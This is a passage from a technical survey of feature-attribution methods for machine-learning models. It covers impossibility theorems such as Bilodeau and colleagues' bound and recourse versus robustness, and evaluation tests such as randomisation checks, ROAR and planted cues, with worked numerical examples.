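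Checking sufficiency with a verifier for thousands of coalitions would take too long, so the nuSHAP program checks it on a sample of inputs. It accepts a set if no sampled input that matches x on those features has a different prediction. Marques-Silva's talk includes a small sample for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a prediction of 1. These are the sampled inputs with a prediction of 0:

| Input | Features that differ from (1, 1, 1, 1) |
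|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

The minimal contrastive sets are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2, 4}. The nuSHAP scores are 2/3 for feature 1, 1/6 each for features 2 and 4, and 0 for feature 3. But if the sample also contained (0, 1, 0, 1) with a prediction of 0, {1, 3} would be contrastive and feature 3 would become relevant. The proof covers only the sample, not the model, as Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge.

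Sparse samples make this worse. If no other sampled input matches x on some feature, that feature alone counts as sufficient, whatever the model does. For real-valued features, the definition allows nearby values to count as a match, and the analyst has to decide how close they must be.

In tests on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, the program used the same samples as the SHAP library. Agreement between their top-ranked features, scored so that 1 means identical rankings, averaged 0.84 on the iris dataset, 0.37 on census data and 0 on the digits. Marques-Silva and colleagues treat the disagreement as evidence that SHAP misleads. However, the test uses nuSHAP as the standard, so it shows that the two definitions produce different rankings, but doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

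### The case for keeping averages

A defender of SHAP can accept these calculations but reject the conclusion, because SHAP scores describe changes in an average output, while relevance concerns what is guaranteed for every input in the domain. Consider a model that outputs 1 if either of two coin flips is 1, at the input (1, 0). The first flip is enough to guarantee the output, so the second is irrelevant, but its SHAP score is −1/8. That score still reflects something true about the model, because learning that the second flip is 0, without knowing the first, lowers the probability of an output of 1 from 3/4 to 1/2.

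The critics' examples also give every input the same probability, including combinations that may never occur in practice. In the two-feature model, if x2 is 1 only a quarter of the time, the score of x1 rises from 0 to α/2. This weakens the example, but the general point still holds. For any other probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, with independent features, one can choose new outputs for the two inputs with x1 = 0 that bring the score of x1 back to zero. How often trained models behave like this on realistic data is still an open question, which counting all Boolean functions doesn't answer.

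Unrealistic inputs can distort relevance too, because a single exception is enough to break a guarantee. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with a high income, except applicants aged exactly 117, whom it rejects because of a programming error. For a 40-year-old with a high income, income alone is not sufficient, because the domain includes age 117. The only minimal sufficient set contains both income and age, and nuSHAP gives each a score of 0.5. SHAP would give age a score close to zero if almost nobody in the data is 117. Limiting the domain to ages between 18 and 100 makes income sufficient and reduces age's nuSHAP score to zero. Analysts therefore need to state the domain when they report nuSHAP scores, just as they need to state the distribution when they report SHAP scores.

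## Checking what may be inferred from the scores

People often infer more from an attribution than its definition supports. If a short credit history adds 12 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk, they may conclude that a longer history would lower the risk. They may also take a score near zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this second inference from a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares death rates between treatment groups.

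Bilodeau and colleagues' paper, a 2022 preprint that appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, works out when such conclusions follow from the scores.

### Inference as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know how the model's output changes as feature j moves from xj − δ to xj + δ with the other features fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises across the interval, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and applies a rule that converts them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule can be as simple as "reject if the score is negative", or it can combine all the scores with a random number.

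Two quantities measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever such model makes this probability lowest.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst such model.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. One who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1 when the user guesses, so the scores provide a guarantee only if some rule for using them gets a sum above 1.

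Two common tasks, recourse and the search for spurious features, fit this form. In recourse, someone wants a different outcome and needs to know which way to move a feature. The null hypothesis is that the average output is higher for values just above xj than for values just below it. In the search for spurious features, the user wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The null hypothesis is that the output stays the same as the feature rises from xj to xj + δ, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε somewhere in that range.

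### Why the scores can't guarantee better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method, and any rule based on its scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A feature can have the same score in two models whose slopes at the input have opposite signs. For example, one model of a single feature t is f(t) = t. Another rises at slope 2 until t = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls at slope −2. With baseline 0 and input 1, t scores 1 in both models, but the slope at the input is 1 in the first and −2 in the second.

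Suppose a rule outputs "falling" with probability q when the score is 1. It is correct for the second model with probability q and for the first with probability 1 − q. Sensitivity is therefore at most q and specificity at most 1 − q, whatever the rule outputs for other scores.

The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours. Take the input t = 1 and the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, and let the output fall inside the interval as 3 − 2t. It equals 1 at the input and 1.2 at t = 0.9. Below 0.9 the model continues as a straight line, and the slope of that line is free. Changing it moves the output at the baseline, and with it the score:

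| Slope of the line below 0.9 | Output at baseline 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.11 | 4 | −3 |
| 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
| 5.78 | −4 | 5 |

A model that rises inside the interval can get any of these scores in the same way. Both models ignore any other features, so a complete and linear method gives those features scores of zero, which don't help distinguish the models either.

As the first section explained, the theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the interval and that the class of models includes suitable piecewise linear functions. A small part of the baseline is enough, but if only 1% lies outside, the line has to shift those outputs 100 times as far as it would if all of the baseline lay outside.

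The theorem covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete ones with more than a few values. It doesn't directly cover the clinical-trial study, because a trial either applies an eligibility rule or doesn't. But the honours student example in the previous section shows that a yes/no feature can score zero and still determine the prediction.

Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that a local explanation fails in some neighbourhood, whereas this theorem concerns the neighbourhood the user asked about.

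Outside knowledge of the right kind can restore the inference. Suppose the user knows that no slope is steeper than 1. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 would then prove that the output rises steadily from baseline to input. But a score of 0 would still fit an output that is either rising or falling at the input, so this knowledge doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

It helps much more to know that the output either never falls or never rises as the feature increases. Then, if the feature is above its value in a single baseline, a positive score from integrated gradients or Shapley values proves that raising the feature never lowers the output.

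### What the gradient adds

The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at x, so it distinguishes the two one-feature models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough δ, the gradient can separate models whose output changes by at most δε/2 from models whose output changes by more than δε, with no errors. Complete and linear methods can't guarantee this however small δ is, because their scores depend on the model's output at a distant baseline.

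The proof holds only when δ is "small enough", and how small depends on the model. A model that is flat between 0.999 and 1.001 and steep outside that range has a gradient of zero at 1, and so does a constant model. A user who fixes δ at 0.01 in advance therefore can't use the gradient to tell the two models apart.

### Are the bad cases typical?

The theorem requires only one pair of counterexample models for each question, and training may never produce such models. It therefore doesn't show that the scores are misleading for any particular trained network, but anyone who relies on the scores has to explain what rules the counterexamples out.

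Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. The first is a result about a simple family of models, at^n − t, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that if the average of t^n over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, a complete and linear score at the input t = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

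For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, so the average of t² is 0.75. If a = 1, the slope at the input is +1. But the output there is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.75, so the score is −0.75. The slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when a exceeds 4, so their signs differ for about 31% of draws.

The proof also assumes that the baseline values average 0, a condition missing from the stated result. If the baseline is the single value 0.866, t² is still 0.75, but the signs disagree for only about 1% of draws. The result shows that very simple models can often produce wrong signs, but how often depends heavily on the baseline.

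The other reason is a set of experiments from 2022, in which Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then used the scores to predict which direction of change gave the higher output and which features changed the output unusually strongly.

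SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks trained on them had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

Some of this may be due to the set-up. The image tests concerned single pixels, which rarely matter much by themselves. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, the bottom of the usual range, and SHAP scored images by masking groups of pixels. The networks were also modest even for 2022, with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the experiments are weak evidence about much larger models. But they are evidence that ordinary training is not enough to make the scores reliable for these tasks.

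### Querying the model instead

The user can often run the model on changed inputs instead of inferring its behavior from the scores. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to d ever raises the output by e or more. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to answer this with a guarantee if the user knows a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the output can change. The user picks n values of the feature at random from this range, runs the model at each, and reports an effect if any output is higher than the original.

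If the output never rises, this never raises a false alarm, so specificity is 1. If the output does rise by e at some value, it must still be above the original at every value less than e/L away. A stretch of width 2e/L would therefore reveal the effect, and each random query lands in it with probability 2e/(Ld). This gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2e/(Ld))^n

With L = 1, d = 0.05 and e = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success. Five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92.

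The formula holds only if the peak is at least e/L from either end of the range. If the output is still rising at the end of the range, half the stretch falls outside it, and the sensitivity of five queries drops to 0.67. Spacing the queries evenly works better here. Three queries, one in the middle of each third of the range, put every value within about 0.0083 of a query, which is less than e/L = 0.01, so they are certain to detect the rise.

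Checking quickly gets harder as more features can change together, such as the ten pixels of a small watermark. Let L now limit the change in output relative to the largest change in any one pixel. The inputs that would reveal the effect form a box that covers 40% of each pixel's range, or about 0.01% of the whole ten-dimensional volume.

| Queries needed | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
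| Random, 90% sensitivity, peak well inside the range | 5 | About 22,000 |
| Random, 90% sensitivity, peak at an end or corner | 11 | About 22 million |
| Evenly spaced grid, certain detection | 3 | 59,049 |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially in the worst case, however the queries are chosen. Testing the ten pixels one at a time would take only 30 queries, but it would miss joint effects, such as that of the two redundant features in the running example at (1, 1).

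The guarantee also holds only if L is a true upper limit on the slopes. Bound propagation can provide such a limit. A limit that is higher than necessary requires more queries but doesn't make the answer wrong. If the limit were 10 instead of 1, reaching 90% sensitivity for one feature would take 57 random queries instead of 5. A value of L estimated from a few samples may be too low, which would void the guarantee.

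### Completeness against weak dependence

The theorem above concerns what a user can infer from the scores. Other impossibility results concern which properties the scores can have at the same time.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) defines weak dependence for piecewise linear models. Within a linear region, the scores may depend only on that region's weights and constant, so every input in the region must get the same scores. The gradient has this property. Integrated gradients doesn't, as the running example shows with (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which lie in the same flat region. With baseline (0, 0), it gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3 at the first input and 1/3 and 2/3 at the second.

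If completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), it conflicts with weak dependence, because the sum of the scores would be constant within a region while the output usually isn't. Srinivas and Fleuret prove a conflict for a looser kind of completeness, which only requires that the output can be calculated from the scores and the input. The weights of a linear model with no constant are complete in this sense, because multiplying them by the input gives the output.

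The proof is a counting argument. With n features, a linear region has n weights and a constant, or n + 1 numbers, but there are only n scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores, and no formula can recover the outputs of both from those scores. This step requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights, because otherwise a method could pack two numbers into one score by interleaving their digits.

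Under the looser definition, the conflict disappears for ReLU networks without biases, and when the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

Complete scores can rank features differently from the slopes at the input. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1 and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at both inputs, but the scores also include the first part of the path, where the output is more sensitive to x2.

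Srinivas and Fleuret avoid this problem by scoring the biases as well. The output of a ReLU network is exactly the sum of all its inputs and biases, each multiplied by its slope. In the running example, this divides the output the same way the basic relevance rule did, with each bias counted as an extra input.

The full-gradient consists of the input slopes and the bias terms. It is constant within each region and, together with the input, determines the output. But it contains a term for every bias in the network, so it isn't a list of one score per feature. Srinivas and Fleuret also combine the terms into a single image map, FullGrad, and acknowledge that the map can't have both properties.

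### Recourse against robustness

A rejected applicant may want scores that show what to change, and may also expect similar applicants to get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can guarantee both.

A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a helpful change whenever the person described by the input x can make one. Formally, the scores must then equal α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some input y that the person can reach, that lies within distance δ of x, and that brings a benefit of at least τ. Any helpful direction will do, and the length of the score vector doesn't matter. A method is robust if its scores are a continuous function of x.

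The theorem assumes that the benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. A large enough benefit must be possible, but only through a change. The inputs must also include a straight segment longer than δ along which the person is allowed to move. Then there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let f(x) = x², and suppose a person wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. If x is below −0.25, only moving left works, and if x is above 0.25, only moving right does. In between, either direction works. A score whose sign indicates the direction to move must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though moving either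 way would work.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that rejects a profile picture unless the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The model's output is the square of that difference, x². If the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero, although lightening or darkening the background would help. SmoothGrad has the same problem, since its score for x² is 2x, which is also zero at x = 0.

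Counterfactual explanations give the nearest input with the desired outcome, so they always provide recourse if it is within reach. But a small change in the input can greatly change the explanation. If the model rejects everyone inside a circle, two people just on either side of its centre have nearly the same features but get opposite advice.

The definition treats the scores as a direction to move in, but not every method's scores are meant to be read that way. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with baseline 0, integrated gradients gives a negative score everywhere except at 0. Someone at a large positive x who wants a lower output should move further right, but a negative score, read as a direction, points left. Integrated gradients correctly divides the change in output here, which is a different task from showing which way to move.

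There are several ways around the theorem:

- The explanation can list all the helpful directions instead of choosing one.
- The model can be simple enough to avoid the conflict. If the inputs with the desired outcome form a convex set, meaning one with no holes or dents, the nearest such input is unique and shifts gradually with x. Pointing to it is then both recourse sensitive and robust. Linear classifiers meet this condition.
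- With a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition. If nobody already has the benefit, it must be possible to divide the people who can be helped into those sent up and those sent down, with a value between neighbouring groups at which nobody can be helped.

When none of these is available, they would give up robustness, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation.

### Rankings that survive retraining

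An analyst may also want to draw conclusions about more than one model, such as that income matters more than debt for predicting default. Training the same network again can reverse that ranking, especially if the two features are correlated. In the earlier example of the duplicated coin flip, a model that uses only x1 and one that uses only x2 make the same predictions on all real data, but marginal Shapley values credit x1 in the first model and x2 in the second.

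Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings by global importance, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP score over a dataset. They define three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the change in output.

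The paper assumes what it calls the Rashomon property, that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties, because a stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models and so contradicts the order of one model's scores.

Faithfulness defined this strictly conflicts with stability even without the third property, because a tie is also unfaithful to any model that scores the two features differently. The choice between three properties arises only if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses a model's order, which allows ties.

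In Caraker and colleagues' survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found a correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of models trained with different random seeds. All the models were accurate, but networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so each map could be correct for its own network.

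One remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and report a tie when the difference is within the noise. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of comparisons in which correlated features swapped order from 18.7% to 3.7%. Pairs with closer scores need more models. If Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, keeping reversals below 5% takes about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models. For one pair in a breast cancer dataset, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which requires about 120 models. A reported tie may therefore mean only that the analyst trained too few models.

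The assumption can also fail when one feature has a clearly larger effect than the other, because every retrained model may then rank that feature first. Caraker and colleagues' experiments don't establish how large the difference has to be. At a correlation of 0.9, reversals disappeared at an effect difference of 0.2 in one experiment, but only at 1.0 in another.

Attribution scores averaged over retrained models describe the training procedure rather than the model in use. A rejected applicant wants to know about the one model that made the decision, so the analyst can rank the features by that model's own scores and accept that the ranking may change if the model is retrained.

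### What would support each claim

Some claims are about the data or the world rather than the model, and even perfect knowledge of the model isn't enough to support them. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to suppressors, which are features with no statistical association with the outcome.

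| Claim | Why a score isn't enough | What would license it |
|---|---|---|
| "Raising this feature very slightly raises the output" | A complete score also depends on a distant baseline | A positive slope at the input |
| "Raising this feature by any amount up to d raises the output" | The output may turn before d | A proof that the slope stays positive over the whole range |
| "This feature has no effect near this input" | Rises and falls can cancel, and a zero slope may hold only at one point | Guaranteed bounds that show no change, or, for effects of at least e, enough queries with a known Lipschitz constant |
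| "The model never uses this feature" | A zero at one input says nothing about other inputs | A proof that the output never depends on it anywhere in the domain |
| "This change would reverse the decision" | Scores don't give the output at the changed input | Running the model on the changed input |
| "These features guarantee the prediction" | Scores can favour features that guarantee nothing | A verifier's proof that the set is sufficient within a stated domain |
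| "This feature has a larger effect than that one in this model" | Methods and baselines can give different orders | A stated measure of effect, and bounds on it that don't overlap |
| "This feature matters more whenever we train such a model" | Retraining can reverse the order | Scores from many retrained models, with a gap clearly larger than the noise |
| "This feature is associated with the outcome" | Suppressors can get large scores | A statistical test on data that include the outcome |
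| "Changing this feature in real life would change the outcome" | The model may use a feature that only accompanies the cause | An experiment, or a causal analysis with stated assumptions |

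## Testing an attribution and reporting it

An analyst should test an attribution method before using its scores as evidence. For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct scores, so each test checks something that good scores should do, such as change when the network changes. It makes sense to start with quick tests that can rule a method out.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new map with the original at each step. In the second, the analyst trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

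If the maps hardly change, they don't depend on what the network learned, so they can't help anyone debug it. Gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided back-propagation failed, and so did a method that multiplies its map by GradCAM's. Their maps looked much the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. This fits the earlier evidence that guided back-propagation partly copies the image.

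With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. The outline remains because both methods multiply gradients by the input or its difference from the baseline. The analyst should therefore compare signed scores and not rely on how the maps look.

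Passing doesn't show that the scores are accurate. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is a practical problem. Researchers often compare maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Noise lowers SSIM, so noisy methods such as gradients look especially sensitive to the weights.

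Binder and colleagues also point out that a partly randomised network may still behave much as it did before. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the intact lower layers, it has no effect on the network's output. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of units feed into another unit through random weights, and the first group's activations are ten times the second's. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's is at least as large only about 3% of the time. An accurate map should therefore stay partly the same after randomisation.

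In a separate test on 1,000 photographs, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method scored highest. The regions chosen by guided back-propagation and several versions of relevance propagation mattered more to the prediction than those chosen by gradients or integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should be used only as a pass/fail check, not to rank methods.

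Even the pass/fail result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided back-propagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. The first version averages the scores over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the input layer up. This reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second compares only the original network with a fully random one. It sorts the scores into bins and measures how evenly they are spread, using the entropy −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of scores in each bin. The result is

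(entropy after randomising − entropy before) / entropy before

If 90% of the scores start in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomising the network splits them equally between the bins, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the result, which is the increase divided by the starting entropy, is about 1.1.

This version ranked guided back-propagation above gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 finding. But it sometimes ranked random scores above those of a real method, so its rankings may be unreliable too. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues count all of them as passing, but a pass is weak evidence for a method if any change is enough. A stricter test would require randomising to change the maps more than retraining the network does.

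### Removing features

A deletion test removes the features with the highest scores first and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds those features first. In the running example, min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 0.5), removing x1 first gives outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0, with an area under the curve of 0.5. Removing x2 first gives 1, 1 and 0, with an area of 0.75. A lower area is better for deletion, so ranking x1 first scores better.

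These curves depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of (1, 0), (2/3, 1/3) and (0.75, 0.25) all get the same result. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey include among the standard measures, also depends on the size of the scores. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output. The predicted drop from removing features is the sum of their scores. The table shows the predicted drop minus the actual drop in the running example, where removing x1 lowers the output by 0.5, removing x2 lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 1.

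| Scores | Without x1 | Without x2 | Without both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to x1 (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Integrated gradients (2/3, 1/3) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Shapley values (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Best possible (2/3, 1/6) | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.028 |

A linear fit to the same three removals gives the best possible scores. If the test made only small changes to the features, the gradient would have zero infidelity instead. The analyst should therefore choose perturbations that match the claim.

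Removal also creates unrealistic inputs. A network that has never seen grey squares may become less confident because a square looks strange, even if it covers nothing important. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) deals with this by retraining, in a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with a constant.
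3. Train new networks on the altered images, several times to average out chance.
4. Compare their test accuracy with that of networks trained after removing random pixels.

If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the method identified information that the remaining pixels couldn't replace. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no drop in accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 for DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided back-propagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

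But a poor result doesn't prove that the scores are wrong about the original network. In the duplicated coin flip from earlier, an accurate method gives x1 all the credit, but removing x1 doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy, because that model can use the copy x2. ROAR measures whether the remaining inputs can replace the removed information, which is closer to predictive-risk relevance than to what one model does. *Null importance* warns against comparing methods on a benchmark unless they target the same kind of relevance.

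The scores can also leak the label. They depend on the class being explained, so the positions of the removed pixels can reveal that class to the new network. For example, a useless method might give its highest score to the top-left pixel when the model predicts "cat" and to the top-right pixel when it predicts "dog". A new network can learn to recognise which pixel was blanked, which keeps accuracy high. The same effect can make a good method look bad. In a related test that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, the useless method looks excellent because the position of the single remaining pixel reveals the class. The analyst can check for leakage by training a classifier on the removal masks alone. If it beats chance, the masks contain information about the label.

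ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing one method's maps improved its result to the level of two methods that already produce smooth maps.

Finally, retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which meant training 120 networks, too many for a large image dataset. A later test, ROAD, avoids retraining, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that it has the same bias towards blurry maps.

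### Planting a known feature

A more direct test uses a model whose behaviour is already known. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes the simplest version: applying the method to a transparent model and comparing the scores with the model's actual reasoning. For a neural network, researchers can plant a cue in the training data and check that the network has learned to use it.

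Comparing the scores with what people would highlight does not test whether the scores reflect what the model uses. An image classifier may recognise a boat from the water around it, so a map that highlights the boat could look right and still be wrong about the model.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one task, a network estimated age from X-rays of hands, and only X-rays of children before puberty had the tag. To check that the network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the tagged class, they counted the network as relying on the tag. They counted a network as normal if no more than 10% switched, for every cue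 and class.

They then used SSIM to compare maps:

| Comparison for the hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

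The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network didn't. For dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag even better than those of the network that used it (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

The last row covers an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. The two networks' maps differed considerably, except with guided back-propagation, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the images. Separately trained networks can also produce different maps for harmless reasons. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

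An analyst who suspects a cue should therefore compute attributions on images that contain it, for the output of the class the cue favours. A more direct test, which needs no attribution, is to add the cue to other images and count how many predictions change. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

Similar tests exist for text. In a protocol described by Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and colleagues plant particular words as shortcuts, verify that the model uses them, and check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. Adebayo and colleagues reported in a 2022 paper that a method's performance depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. A method that finds one planted word may therefore miss another.

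*UNMASK* (2026) includes a test that screens text classifiers for cues that nobody planted. The test takes texts that don't belong to the class a cue suggests, and compares how often the classifier assigns them to that class with and without the cue. Suppose exclamation marks usually accompany positive reviews, and a classifier labels as positive 30 of 200 negative reviews that contain them (15%) but only 80 of 1,000 that don't (8%). A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (z = 3.1). But the two groups of reviews may differ in other ways, so *UNMASK* uses the test only to choose which cues to examine further with edited texts.

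### Repeating, changing the input and retraining

The simplest stability test, already described for LIME, is to rerun the method with different random seeds. The variation between runs shows the sampling error, but not errors that recur in every run. If an analyst can compute exact values, comparing the attributions with them reveals both kinds of error.

The next step is to change the input slightly and measure max-sensitivity, the largest change in the scores for any input within a chosen distance of the original. A low value alone proves little, because a method that always gave every feature a score of 0.5 would be perfectly stable. *Null importance* similarly argues that a stable score can consistently measure the wrong thing.

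A high value is ambiguous too, because the network itself may treat the two inputs differently, and scores that change along with the prediction may be accurate. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 to an image's pixels, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies.

To separate the attribution method's instability from the network's, Kiourti and colleagues count two inputs as similar only if they are close and the network gives them the same predicted class and nearly the same logit for that class. For each image, they train a generator to produce such inputs, then measure the average distance between their attribution scores and the original's. Training the generator took about 46 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and three minutes on chest X-rays.

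They compared well-trained networks with ones they had stopped training early. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network was 83.9% accurate and the other was 56.9% accurate. An existing sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the better network but fourth for the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on all three datasets tested.

That consistency is useful, but it doesn't prove that the measure captures only the method's faults. The experiments allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, enough to lower a two-class probability from 0.998 to 0.73. Even identical outputs can have different causes. The function max(x1, x2) outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient is correct at both points, yet this change would worsen its score on the new measure.

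More stable scores can also be less accurate. In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method, but its scores were the worst match for the effects of removing pixels. Sarpong and Commey, however, report that smoothing scores makes them more stable and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase their infidelity.

The last stability test is to retrain the network with different seeds and compare the scores. This test matters only for claims about the training procedure or the data, since retraining can swap the ranks of correlated features. People can also deliberately change the scores while leaving the predictions almost the same.

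### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Much of this disagreement may come from comparing different quantities. In the running example, the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give different scores, and each is correct by its own definition. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking three things before concluding that two methods really disagree:

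1. Do they explain the same output, using the same features?
2. Do they use the same baseline and value function?
3. Does the difference remain when both methods get many more samples or steps?

Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that an attribution is correct either, because the methods can share a weakness. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP may both query the model on the same kind of unrealistic inputs.

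Different tests also rank the methods differently. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure often came last on another. An analyst who tries several tests and reports only the most favorable result can therefore make almost any method look good. Choosing the tests in advance and reporting all the results prevents this.

### Whether the scores help people

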